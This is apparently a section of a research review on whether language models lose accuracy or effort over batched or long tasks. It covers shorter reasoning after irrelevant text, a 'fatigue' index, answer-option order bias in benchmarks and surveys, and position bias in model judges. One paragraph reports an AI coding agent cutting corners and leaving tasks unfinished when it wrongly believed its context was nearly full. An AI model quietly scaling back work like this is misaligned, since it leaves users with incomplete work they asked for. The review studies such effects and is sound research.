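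Besides size, systems differ in whether the questions in a request can interact. Nineteen of the models in *JevBench* handle each question separately, and all of them passed every test of whether the rest of the batch affects an answer. The two that failed process several questions together. Reversing the order of the questions left OpenThai-SystemOne's answers unchanged in 13% of tests and Bespoke-Nimble-9B's in 4%. Adding questions at the end never changed OpenThai-SystemOne's earlier answers, because it computes each answer only from what comes before it. Bespoke-Nimble-9B includes every question in the prompt for each answer, and its answers stayed the same in only 58% of the tests that varied the batch size.

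The models in REST date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can solve much harder problems. In October 2026, *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* still described losses from combining tasks, even in frontier models, and a way to reduce them. A stronger model may need less reasoning to solve an AIME problem and may handle five together as easily as DeepSeek-R1 handled school arithmetic. A fair test of fatigue in such a model would therefore use questions that are still hard for it, rotate them through every position, and leave enough room for a full answer to each.

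## Measures of effort: reasoning length and internal signals

A wrong answer late in a batch could mean that the model took less care or that it met a problem it couldn't solve. Researchers with access to a reasoning model's written working can measure effort more directly by counting how many tokens it uses and how often it checks its work. REST counted tokens for questions answered together in a single response. A cleaner comparison keeps the problem the same and changes only the text around it.

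### The same problem after other text

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) made that comparison with five reasoning models and 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each model attempted the problems alone, in pairs, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays (labelled "old data" in the prompt), and as the second question in a conversation that began with an unrelated problem. The models could use up to 80,000 reasoning tokens and almost never ran out, so a tight limit can't explain the results. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens per problem, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets.

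| Model | Alone | In a pair | After Shakespeare | Second in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 (74.5%) | 20,165 (62.4%) | 16,415 (67.8%) | 17,404 (67.0%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 (72.7%) | 5,635 (52.8%) | 6,252 (67.0%) | 7,530 (71.0%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 (73.8%) | 17,408 (64.0%) | 11,876 (64.0%) | 19,831 (69.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 (82.8%) | 13,653 (67.0%) | 19,879 (80.3%) | 21,693 (82.5%) |
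| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 (74.8%) | 19,630 (65.0%) | 23,380 (70.8%) | 30,421 (72.8%) |

The reasoning got shorter in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and accuracy fell in all of them, though sometimes by less than a point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash had the largest reduction. It wrote 74% less when a question came second in a conversation, but its accuracy only fell from 89.6% to 88.7%. gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% less after Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Evidently only some of the missing reasoning was unnecessary, so length is only a rough measure of useful effort.

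A few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH500 by 18%, and longer insertions shortened it by half. Reasoning also got gradually shorter as turns were added to a conversation. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each, the loss of accuracy after Shakespeare text was mostly on the medium and hard problems. Satisficing theory predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that easy problems don't need rechecking.

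### Fewer second looks

On MATH500, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 3,421 tokens per problem when given the problem alone and 2,375 when the problem followed text by Shakespeare. It stated its first candidate answer after an average of 797 and 698 tokens, respectively. About nine-tenths of the reduction therefore came after that first answer, where a model usually checks its result or tries another method.

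To test whether checks were shorter only because the earlier reasoning differed, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model write that stretch again with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model finished its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 11%, 10% and 5% of cases, respectively. The reasoning before the cut was identical, so the extra text must have caused the difference.

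Qwen3-32B mentioned the plays only in brief asides in its working, so the effect didn't come from confusion. In one aside, the model wrote that the problem might come from *Coriolanus*, then wrote that the play was just old data and returned to the mathematics.

The extra text did raise the model's stated confidence. Rodionov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rate unfinished solutions that it had written without extra text. It gave the top rating to 62.0% of them when they stood alone and to 90.4% when they followed 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

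Adding Shakespeare to the prompt made checks rarer and less effective. When Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to Gemma 4's working, its accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to only 68.3% with the Shakespeare still in the prompt, and to 71.8% with it removed. With the same addition, Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.5% and 69.3%, well short of the 74.5% it had scored on the problems alone.

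### Reduced care or an unfamiliar prompt?

This is the closest evidence in models to reduced care in people. The problem stays the same and the models have plenty of room to work, but they do less checking, which a tired student might also skip. However, fatigue requires completed work, and a model given 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before the problem hasn't done any. On the olympiad problems, all five models reasoned more briefly after the plays than after an earlier problem, which is the opposite of what fatigue would predict.

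On GPQA, however, four of the five models wrote less after one earlier question than after the plays, even though a single exchange is presumably much shorter than 64,000 tokens. Something other than length must have mattered. The models may have written less because they had already completed a question, or because they copied the earlier answer, which may have appeared in the chat history as a short answer without the long reasoning behind it. Copying is also one of the rival explanations for shorter reasoning in late slots.

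Each olympiad problem appeared once in first position and once in second, so the pairs directly test the effect of position. Qwen3.5-27B solved 66.8% of the problems in first position and 58.0% in second, a drop consistent with fatigue. gpt-oss-120b solved 63.8% and 64.3%, and in pairs of programming problems it solved 51% of the first and 86% of the second. All four models with results by position also scored 6.8 to 14.5 points lower on the first olympiad problem in a pair than on problems given alone, although they had not yet finished any other problem.

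Training may be a better explanation. If models learn to reason on problems that stand alone, any extra text makes the prompt unfamiliar. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* suggests something similar about tasks that run to millions of tokens, since models probably practised on much shorter ones. Results for Olmo 3, a family of open models, fit this explanation. When a problem came after a passage of Shakespeare, the version without reasoning training wrote more than it did on the problem alone, while all three reasoning versions wrote less.

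Rodionov and colleagues then trained one of the reasoning versions further, on examples that often began with irrelevant text. When Shakespeare came before the problem, the model's reasoning grew from 1,908 to 2,806 tokens, almost as long as for problems alone. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.8%, still below the 96.1% it scored on problems alone after the retraining. A learned habit can therefore explain most of the shortening. Asking gpt-oss-120b for maximum effort did not reduce the shortening, and its reasoning was still 51% shorter when Shakespeare came first.

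### The "cognitive fatigue" index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, look for fatigue in a model's internal signals. They define it as a gradual loss of coherence and reliability while a model writes a long text. Their index combines three signals at each token $t$:

$$FI_t = 0.40\,\phi_A(A_t) + 0.25\,\phi_D(D_t) + 0.35\,\phi_E(E_t).$$

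$A_t$ is the last layer's attention to the prompt. $D_t$ is the distance between the model's current internal state, a long list of numbers, and its state at the end of the prompt. $E_t$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Each $\phi$ converts a signal into a penalty between 0 and 1. The penalty rises when attention to the prompt falls, when the internal state drifts, or when entropy leaves a "healthy" band from 3.8 to 5.0. A prediction that puts almost all the probability on one token therefore gets nearly the full entropy penalty, even if that token is right.

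The main tests used OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, and 27,405 texts of up to 120 tokens (about 90 words). Across three question-answering sets, the index correlated with the share of repeated text at 0.82 to 0.86, below the 0.94 in the paper's abstract. The correlation was only about 0.4 when Marwah and colleagues used just the first 20 tokens. Repetitive text also tends to have low entropy, so the index partly measures the repetition it is meant to predict. In one test of identifying the most repetitive texts, the index scored 0.976 and entropy alone scored 0.954, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

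None of this shows that the index predicts wrong answers. Marwah and colleagues say that it doesn't cover factual errors, or ignored instructions that don't lead to repetition. A companion paper, *Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), tried four ways of lowering the index on a single question. They lowered it from 0.36 to between 0.31 and 0.34, but the paper gives no accuracy figures. One method adjusted the entropy directly, so it would lower the index even if the answer didn't improve.

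The index also rose sharply within the first five tokens, which is very early for a fatigue effect. When the context held 1,446 tokens instead of 192, attention to the prompt was close to zero from the start of the output. "Long-context degradation" describes that result just as well. The index may be useful as a live warning of repetitive text, but calling it fatigue doesn't identify a new cause. Marwah and colleagues describe the term as an intentional analogy.

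### Decline along a single answer

Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (October 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on far longer answers. The model was asked to copy meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. The texts ran from 20 to 10,240 words and the lists from 1 to 256 rules. A program checked 642,430 replacements. The words were in random order, so late replacements were no harder in themselves than early ones.

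Accuracy held steady at the start of an answer and then fell. Once it began to fall, each doubling of a word's position divided the odds of a correct replacement by about 14. Kutomanov defines "fatigue capacity" as the position at which, when replacements are rare, the expected share of correct replacements has dropped to a given level. For a level of 95%, fatigue capacity was about 3,300 words, give or take 570.

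The scoring makes this decline hard to interpret. In 995 of the 2,958 requests, the model lost its place in the text or stopped before the end, and every replacement after that point counted as wrong. These automatic failures make up about 28% of replacements. A model that made no errors for 1,000 words and then skipped a line would look the same in late positions as one that had become less accurate.

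Kutomanov also tried predicting accuracy from the number of replacements already due instead of the word's position. The two measures mostly rose together through the answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of work done from that of text written. Kutomanov suggests that the rule list becomes harder to use as the model gets further from it, but did not test this.

### How attention could cause a decline

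To choose the next token, a model draws on earlier text through many attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$, then converts the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Attention weights add up to 1, so every new token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a grading instruction has 100 tokens, each with 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. With 1,000 ordinary tokens in the context, the instruction receives 67% of the attention. With 10,000, it receives 17%. A trained model can compensate by scoring the instruction higher as the text grows, so this dilution doesn't necessarily do harm. Any harm it does comes from the amount of text, whether or not that text contains completed work.

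Causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, adds a bias towards the start. Suppose three tokens pass through two layers, and each token spreads its attention evenly over every token it can reach. After the first layer, the first token holds only its own content, the second holds equal parts of the first token's content and its own, and the third holds an even mix of all three. The second layer averages these results for the last token, so 61% of its content comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from the third. Real models also carry each token's own content forward separately, and many favour nearby tokens, which counteracts this bias.

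Together these effects can make a model give more weight to the start and end of a text. Marwah and colleagues found that evidence at the front of a prompt got 5 to 10 times as much attention as the same evidence in the middle or at the end. Kutomanov cites Liu and colleagues, who found that models answered questions best when the relevant document came first or last. In a batch, this bias would affect even the first verdict, because the model has already read all the items.

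Models can also pick out the wrong item. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B for items by their position in lists of 20. The model was right 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and 16.1% when counting from the end, although it could count the whole list without error. Labelling each item in a grading batch should help, since the model can then search for the label.

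### Earlier errors and earlier answers

A model may also be more likely to make an error when its context already contains many errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. In a task that didn't depend on older turns, they let Gemma3 12B see only its most recent ones, and it kept working correctly for longer when it could see fewer. Telling models to check their own work didn't fully remove the effect.

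Hiding old turns removes errors, but it also shortens the context. Sinha and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which they injected errors into a history of fixed length and varied only the number of errors. Models made more mistakes when their history contained more errors. This effect is carryover, though it can look exactly like fatigue in an accuracy curve.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced the model's earlier responses in real chats with one-sentence summaries. A model judge often rated the new replies as good as or better than those written with the full history. When users revealed arithmetic problems piece by piece, deleting the model's earlier responses recovered part of the accuracy it had lost.

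Huang and colleagues also looked at 96 replies by GPT-5.2 that wrongly carried over an earlier assumption, false fact or piece of code. When they replaced the model's earlier responses with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96, so length probably did not cause those errors. The test is weaker evidence about how length affects quality in general, since a model can hardly repeat a false fact that is no longer in its context.

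Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, scored the final answers instead. They took 2,973 conversations in which a user revealed a task gradually, replaced each earlier response with "Acknowledged.", and had the model generate its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. On a smaller set of 264 conversations, the score rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the original length, so the gain didn't come from shortening the history.

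The effect of removing models' earlier responses varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming, where the earlier code was probably useful. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier responses. If completed work simply reduced performance, removing it should help more consistently.

Li and colleagues then replaced one response at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing, and how close the response was to the end made almost no difference. In Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention a response received didn't predict whether replacing it would help, so attention may be a poor measure of care.

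### Shortcuts near the context limit

A model may also cut its work short when it estimates that it is running out of context. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, and that this estimate was often wrong, with plenty of room remaining. When Cognition enabled a million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, the model worked normally again.

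This was an engineering report rather than a controlled experiment, but it describes reduced effort more directly than a falling accuracy curve does. The fix also suggests that the cause was not fatigue, because it changed how much room the model appeared to have but not the work already completed. An experimenter could test this in a batch by keeping the earlier items fixed and changing only the stated token limit.

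## Answer-option order in multiple-choice benchmarks and opinion surveys

Option order can change a model's answer even when the prompt contains only one item. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. A school science question asked which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. The model answered A, heat. The options were then rotated until each had appeared once at every letter, and the model chose A every time, so its four answers were heat, electrical, solar and light. The content still had some influence. When heat was at B, the model gave it a probability of 44% and the option at A 56%.

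### How the place of the key changes a score

Test designers call the correct option the key. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, and a model can answer 60 of them and picks A for the other 40. Its score depends on how many of those 40 questions have A as the key.

| Keys of the 40 unsure questions | Always choosing A | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over A to D | 70% | 70% |
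| All at A | 100% | 70% |
| None at A | 60% | 70% |

A model's habit of choosing a particular option position can raise its score by 30 points or lower it by 10 if the correct answers are unevenly distributed across positions. If they are evenly distributed, the habit can't be detected from the score, because always choosing A earns as much as guessing at random.

Some benchmarks don't spread correct answers evenly across option positions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that the source data for GPQA Diamond always lists the correct answer first, so a model that always picks A would get full marks if the tester forgot to shuffle the options. The study kept that order when it tested people, who chose the first option on 38.2% of GPQA questions and 20.9% of questions from other sets. It treats the difference as a possible position bias, but people who knew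 the answer would also have chosen the first option.

Models that write multiple-choice questions also distribute the correct answers unevenly across the options. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tend to put it at B, and nearly all models use D too rarely. A benchmark built from such questions would favour any model that tends to choose the same positions when unsure.

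A tester can detect the habit without knowing the correct answers. If a model sticks to the same option through all four rotations, its answers land once on each letter. Only questions whose answer changes, or flips, can make the letter counts uneven. Ok and colleagues show that

$$\text{SD of letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{SD of letter shares among flipped questions},$$

where SD is the standard deviation across the letters. In the example, 40% of questions flip and all their answers land on A. The model therefore picks A 55% of the time and each other letter 15%, which gives an SD of $0.40 \times 0.433 = 0.173$. A model that flipped on 80% of questions but leaned half as strongly towards A would have the same SD, so a single bias score can't distinguish an unstable model from one with a strong favourite.

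### A favourite letter or a favourite place?

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer to the same letter for every question in MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The scores of models at the time changed a lot, though the questions and options stayed the same.

| Model | Original order | All keys at A | At B | At C | At D |
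|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

With every key at A, LLaMA-30B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been 14 points ahead in the original order. Falcon-40B-Instruct leaned the other way.

These scores can't show whether a model favours the letter D or the last position, because D is always last. The same problem came up in *PageRecall* (2026), where a question-answering system chose D on 22 of 50 questions. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two in GPT-3.5 Turbo by shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option and A the third. They measured bias as the spread in accuracy across the different letters of the correct answer. Shuffling hardly changed this spread, which went from 5.5 to 5.1 points. When they removed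 the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the spread across positions of the correct answer was only 1.0 points. They concluded that the main cause was a preference for certain letters.

That conclusion is less certain for other models. Removing the letters also changes how a model answers. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of whole options instead of single letters. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

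Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, shuffled the letters and positions of survey answers independently to separate the two effects. Small models preferred the letter A more strongly than the first position. When they replaced the letter B with I, small models favoured I instead, perhaps because both A and I often begin English sentences. With less distinctive letters such as R, S and N, the letter preference weakened somewhat and the position preference grew.

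By contrast, a more recent paper, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), found that an option's position affected models' choices more than its letter did. It tested three models on the options from 400 legal questions, without showing them the questions. Whether position or letter matters more therefore seems to depend on the model, the labels and the task.

### PriDe

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of two things, its belief in the option there and a fixed preference for that letter, called the prior. PriDe works in four steps:

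1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation. The correct answers aren't needed.
2. For each sampled question, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations, then convert the averages back into probabilities that sum to 1. Every option has stood at every letter, so the options' content cancels out and the preference for letters remains.
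3. Average these preferences over the sample to get the prior.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the largest result.

Suppose the model's prior is 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.15 for D. On a new question, it gives the letters probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.08, so it would normally answer A. Dividing each probability by the prior for that letter gives 1.13, 1.40, 0.60 and 0.53, so the corrected answer is B. If the prior is estimated by asking 5% of the questions in all four rotations, the method needs an average of 1.15 requests per question, compared with four if every question is asked in every rotation.

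Because letters normally appear in alphabetical order, the prior includes preferences for both letters and positions, and PriDe can correct for them without separating the two. PriDe needs the model's probability for each letter, which GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't provide, so Zheng and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 100 sampled answers.

Ok and colleagues tested PriDe on 41 open models and found that it mostly corrects the models' lean toward particular letters. On questions with at least three options, it narrowed the average accuracy gap between the best and worst letters for the correct answer from 16.7 to 9.6 points. But the flip rate hardly changed, with 3.5% of questions no longer flipping and 2.7% starting to flip, because a single prior can't correct a preference that varies from question to question.

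### Size, language and reasoning

Most of the early research used English questions and models that are now old. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight newer models, from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion parameters. They ran about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, placing every correct answer at A in the first run, then at B, C and D. They also ran 1,425 questions each in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scores across the four placements, with extended reasoning switched off.

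| Model | English, direct answer | English, direct answer after five examples | English, "Let's think step by step" | Other four languages, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
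| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (size not published) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model has the largest gap in the first two columns, but among the other models the gap doesn't consistently shrink as size increases. With direct answers and no examples, Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a larger gap than DeepSeek-V3.2.

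Language made a clearer difference, and all eight models had a larger average gap in the other languages than in English. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic but only 2.6 in Chinese. Some of the smallest gaps may be noise, since the best and worst of four scores will differ by chance. With 1,425 questions, 85% accuracy and independent runs, the gap expected by chance would be about 2 points. Using the same questions in all four runs makes the expected gap smaller.

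Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the English gap in six of the eight models. It made no difference for GPT-5.2 and slightly increased the gap in DeepSeek-V3.2. In 2023, the same request reduced Zheng and colleagues' measure for GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 5.5 to 4.5, so newer models seem to benefit more from it.

Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as almost immune to position bias, based on tests of two DeepSeek models. Extended reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.2 less biased, but DeepSeek-V4 already had so little bias with step-by-step prompting that there was hardly any left to remove. The result is encouraging, but two models from one company are limited evidence for a general claim.

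### What remains in strong models

Flip rates can exaggerate the bias in commercial models because these models may answer the same prompt differently when asked twice. Ok and colleagues checked for this with 535 MMLU questions. gpt-6.1-sol changed 1.6% of its answers when the options were reordered and 1.7% when they stayed in the same order. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only gpt-6-luna changed significantly more answers after reordering, 21.0% compared with 16.8%. None of the three models showed a detectable bias towards particular letters.

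*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports similar stability on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the answer options changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for leading models and 25% to 30% for small ones, but did not significantly change any model's accuracy. The paper attributes the small models' changes to randomness, since about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. But a model biased toward one letter could produce the same balance, because shuffling moves some correct answers to that letter and others away from it.

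Some bias remains on other tasks. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions about videos. GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse no longer favoured the first option, but they chose the last one too rarely. On one benchmark, the gap was 1.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6 for Muse, and on another it was 4.6 points for Muse.

Option order can matter more when there are ten options. *ABCD* (2026) found that many models scored highest on MMLU-Pro, a harder, ten-option version of MMLU, when the options were in their published order, and attributed this to reliance on position. Memorising the published questions during training could also produce this result.

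The direction of option bias is disputed, as *GYROval* (2026) says. Its size doesn't look settled either, although the paper calls it well established. The size ranges from nothing detectable to more than 50 points, depending on the model, the language and the prompt. It is reasonable to expect a gap of a few points or less when a strong model answers ordinary benchmark questions in English.

### Opinion questions

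An opinion question has no correct answer, so an order effect changes the opinion that the survey reports. Researchers have used models to stand in for survey respondents, so it matters whether option order affects the models' answers and whether it affects people's answers in the same way.

Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether language models react to changes in a question as people do. They gave nine models 2,578 pairs of questions, in which the second version contained a change known to affect people's answers, such as a different option order. According to the summary of their results in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models generally didn't reproduce the human pattern. Models trained on human feedback were less sensitive to the changes that affect people and more sensitive to changes that don't. A model's answers shifting the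 same way as people's is therefore weak evidence of a human-like cause, since the model may shift just as much after an edit that people would ignore.

Acquiescence didn't carry over reliably either. In a 2025 follow-up with 37,975 question variations about legal texts, Braun found that models tended to answer "No" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that some models strongly favored "Yes" and others "No".

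Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. All the models showed a bias involving the letter A. The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible option orders, or over a sample of them when there were too many. After averaging, the answers of models without instruction training were split almost evenly among the options on every question. For example, these models were about as likely to answer "yes" as "no" when asked whether a person had given birth in the past year, although most people answer "no".

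Instruction-trained models varied more from question to question, but not in a way that matched the population. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. This affects studies of which social group a model most resembles, because a model that splits its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most divided, whatever that group believes. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the probabilities of answer letters, and cite later work showing that these may not match what a model writes in its own words.

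Newer studies still find large order effects, now mostly in favour of late options. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models, using World Values Survey questions. All nine favoured the last option, though by different amounts, and larger models were generally more robust. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale in a random half of its samples. On a 0-to-1 scale, the average answer differed by about 0.20 between the two orders, which is four-fifths of a step on a five-point scale.

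The title of Rupprecht and colleagues' paper calls such biases human-like, but the resemblance is partial, because people typically show recency bias when options are read aloud rather than written.

### Does the bias grow late in a batch?

If models satisficed more as they worked through a batch, option order should affect late items more than early ones. None of the studies described here tested this, and perhaps no one has. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had models fill in the whole 25-question survey in sequence, with earlier answers in the context, but didn't report order bias for each question.

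The closest evidence comes from prompts that place a few solved examples before the test item. Five examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 10.1, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 3.6 to 2.2. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, five examples changed LLaMA-30B's bias against C into a bias towards it. Answered items can therefore change option bias a great deal, but a change of direction looks more like carryover from the examples than fatigue.

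Option bias might also grow over a long list of items, because models may reason less about the later ones. Rodionov and colleagues found that models reason more briefly when other text or another problem comes first, and Li and colleagues found that reasoning usually reduces option bias. Nobody seems to have tested the two effects together.

Even if the bias did grow, reduced effort would be only one possible explanation. Across the 41 open models, Ok and colleagues found that flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. Anything that makes a model less certain about late items, including a long prompt, could therefore increase the flip rate. This extra uncertainty could produce more flips without a stronger preference for any letter or position, so it would help to report that preference separately from the flip rate.

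The experiment is feasible. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that can randomise the order of questions and the order of options within each question. An experimenter could put the same item early and late in a batch, rotate its options in both places, and balance the letters of the earlier answers so that the model can't just copy a common letter.

Detecting whether the effect of option order changes between early and late items requires a large sample. Suppose moving the correct answer from A to D lowers a model's accuracy by 4 points on early items and 6 points on late ones. The 2-point increase is a difference between two differences, which makes it harder to estimate than a single difference. If accuracy is near 80% and answers are independent, an 80% chance of detecting the increase requires about 12,500 answers for each of the four combinations of answer position and item position,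 or 50,000 in all. That is about four times as many as detecting a simple 2-point fall in accuracy requires, although asking the same questions in every combination would reduce the number.

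## Order-swap experiments on model judges

A model judge that picks the better of two responses is answering a two-option multiple-choice question, so it can be biased by the order of the options, just like a model taking a benchmark. There is often no answer key, but a swap test can still detect the bias. The judge compares the responses twice, each time in a fresh context, with response A first in one prompt and response B first in the other. If it picks A both times, the order didn't change the verdict. If it picks the first response both times, its verdicts contradict each other, and at least one must be wrong.

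Researchers have known about position bias for almost as long as they have used models as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured it by swapping the order of the responses, and found that most judges of the time favoured the first one.

### Consistency and direction

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, use three measures. Repetition stability is the share of runs that give the most common verdict when the same prompt is repeated, averaged over prompts. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the same response wins in both orders. Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first slot to 1 for one that always picks the second. With two responses and no option to declare a tie, the last two measures come down to

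$$\text{position consistency} = 1 - f - s, \qquad \text{preference fairness} = s - f,$$

where $f$ is the share of pairs in which the first slot wins both times and $s$ is the share in which the second slot does. The table shows invented verdicts from two judges on four pairs.

| Pair | Judge X, A first | Judge X, B first | Judge Y, A first | Judge Y, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
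| 2 | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | B | A | B |
| 4 | A | B | B | A |

Swapping the order of the responses changes both judges' verdicts on pairs 3 and 4, so each judge has a position consistency of 50%. Judge X picks whichever response comes first on both of these pairs, which gives it a preference fairness of −0.5. Judge Y favours the first position on one pair and the second on the other, so its preference fairness is 0. If a company always listed its own chatbot's response first, judge X would favour that chatbot, while judge Y would only make the results noisier.

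Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had a consistency of 0.70 on MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks, but their fairness scores were 0.22 and 0.06, respectively. By the formula, Claude 3 Opus picked the second slot in both orders on about 26% of pairs and the first slot in both orders on 4%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 18% and 12%.

### Telling bias from noise

A judge can also pick different winners by chance when the order is swapped. If it picks answer A with probability $a$ in either order, its two choices will differ in $2a(1-a)$ of swap tests, which is at most half. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this limit to identify judges whose choices must depend on position. A Gemma model reversed its choice on 78.8% of pairs, well above the limit. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first slot 88% of the time would have about the same reversal rate. Below 50%, the reversal rate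 alone can't separate bias from noise, so the experimenter also has to run each order more than once.

Repetition on its own doesn't reveal bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable but useless. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect agreement with itself. It was also the most biased judge. Across both orders, it chose the response in the same position about 69% of the time.

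Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, had three models judge each pair 12 times in each order, across five datasets. In every dataset, at least 94% of pairs got the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the two orders. For example, a judge that slightly prefers A and also favours the first slot would pick A every time when A comes first, but its verdict may vary when B comes first because the two preferences conflict. They also found that a judge could favour the first slot on one pair and the second on another in the same dataset, so an average bias near zero doesn't mean that order is harmless.

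How a researcher repeats the trials also affects how the results can be interpreted. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the first response won the majority on 72% of pairs. The figures are hard to reconcile because the order was random in each trial. If the verdicts record which response won, the 72% could reflect a preference for one model's writing. If they record which slot won, a judge with a firm preference for one response would split its verdicts evenly between the two slots, and the 13.6% would not measure instability.

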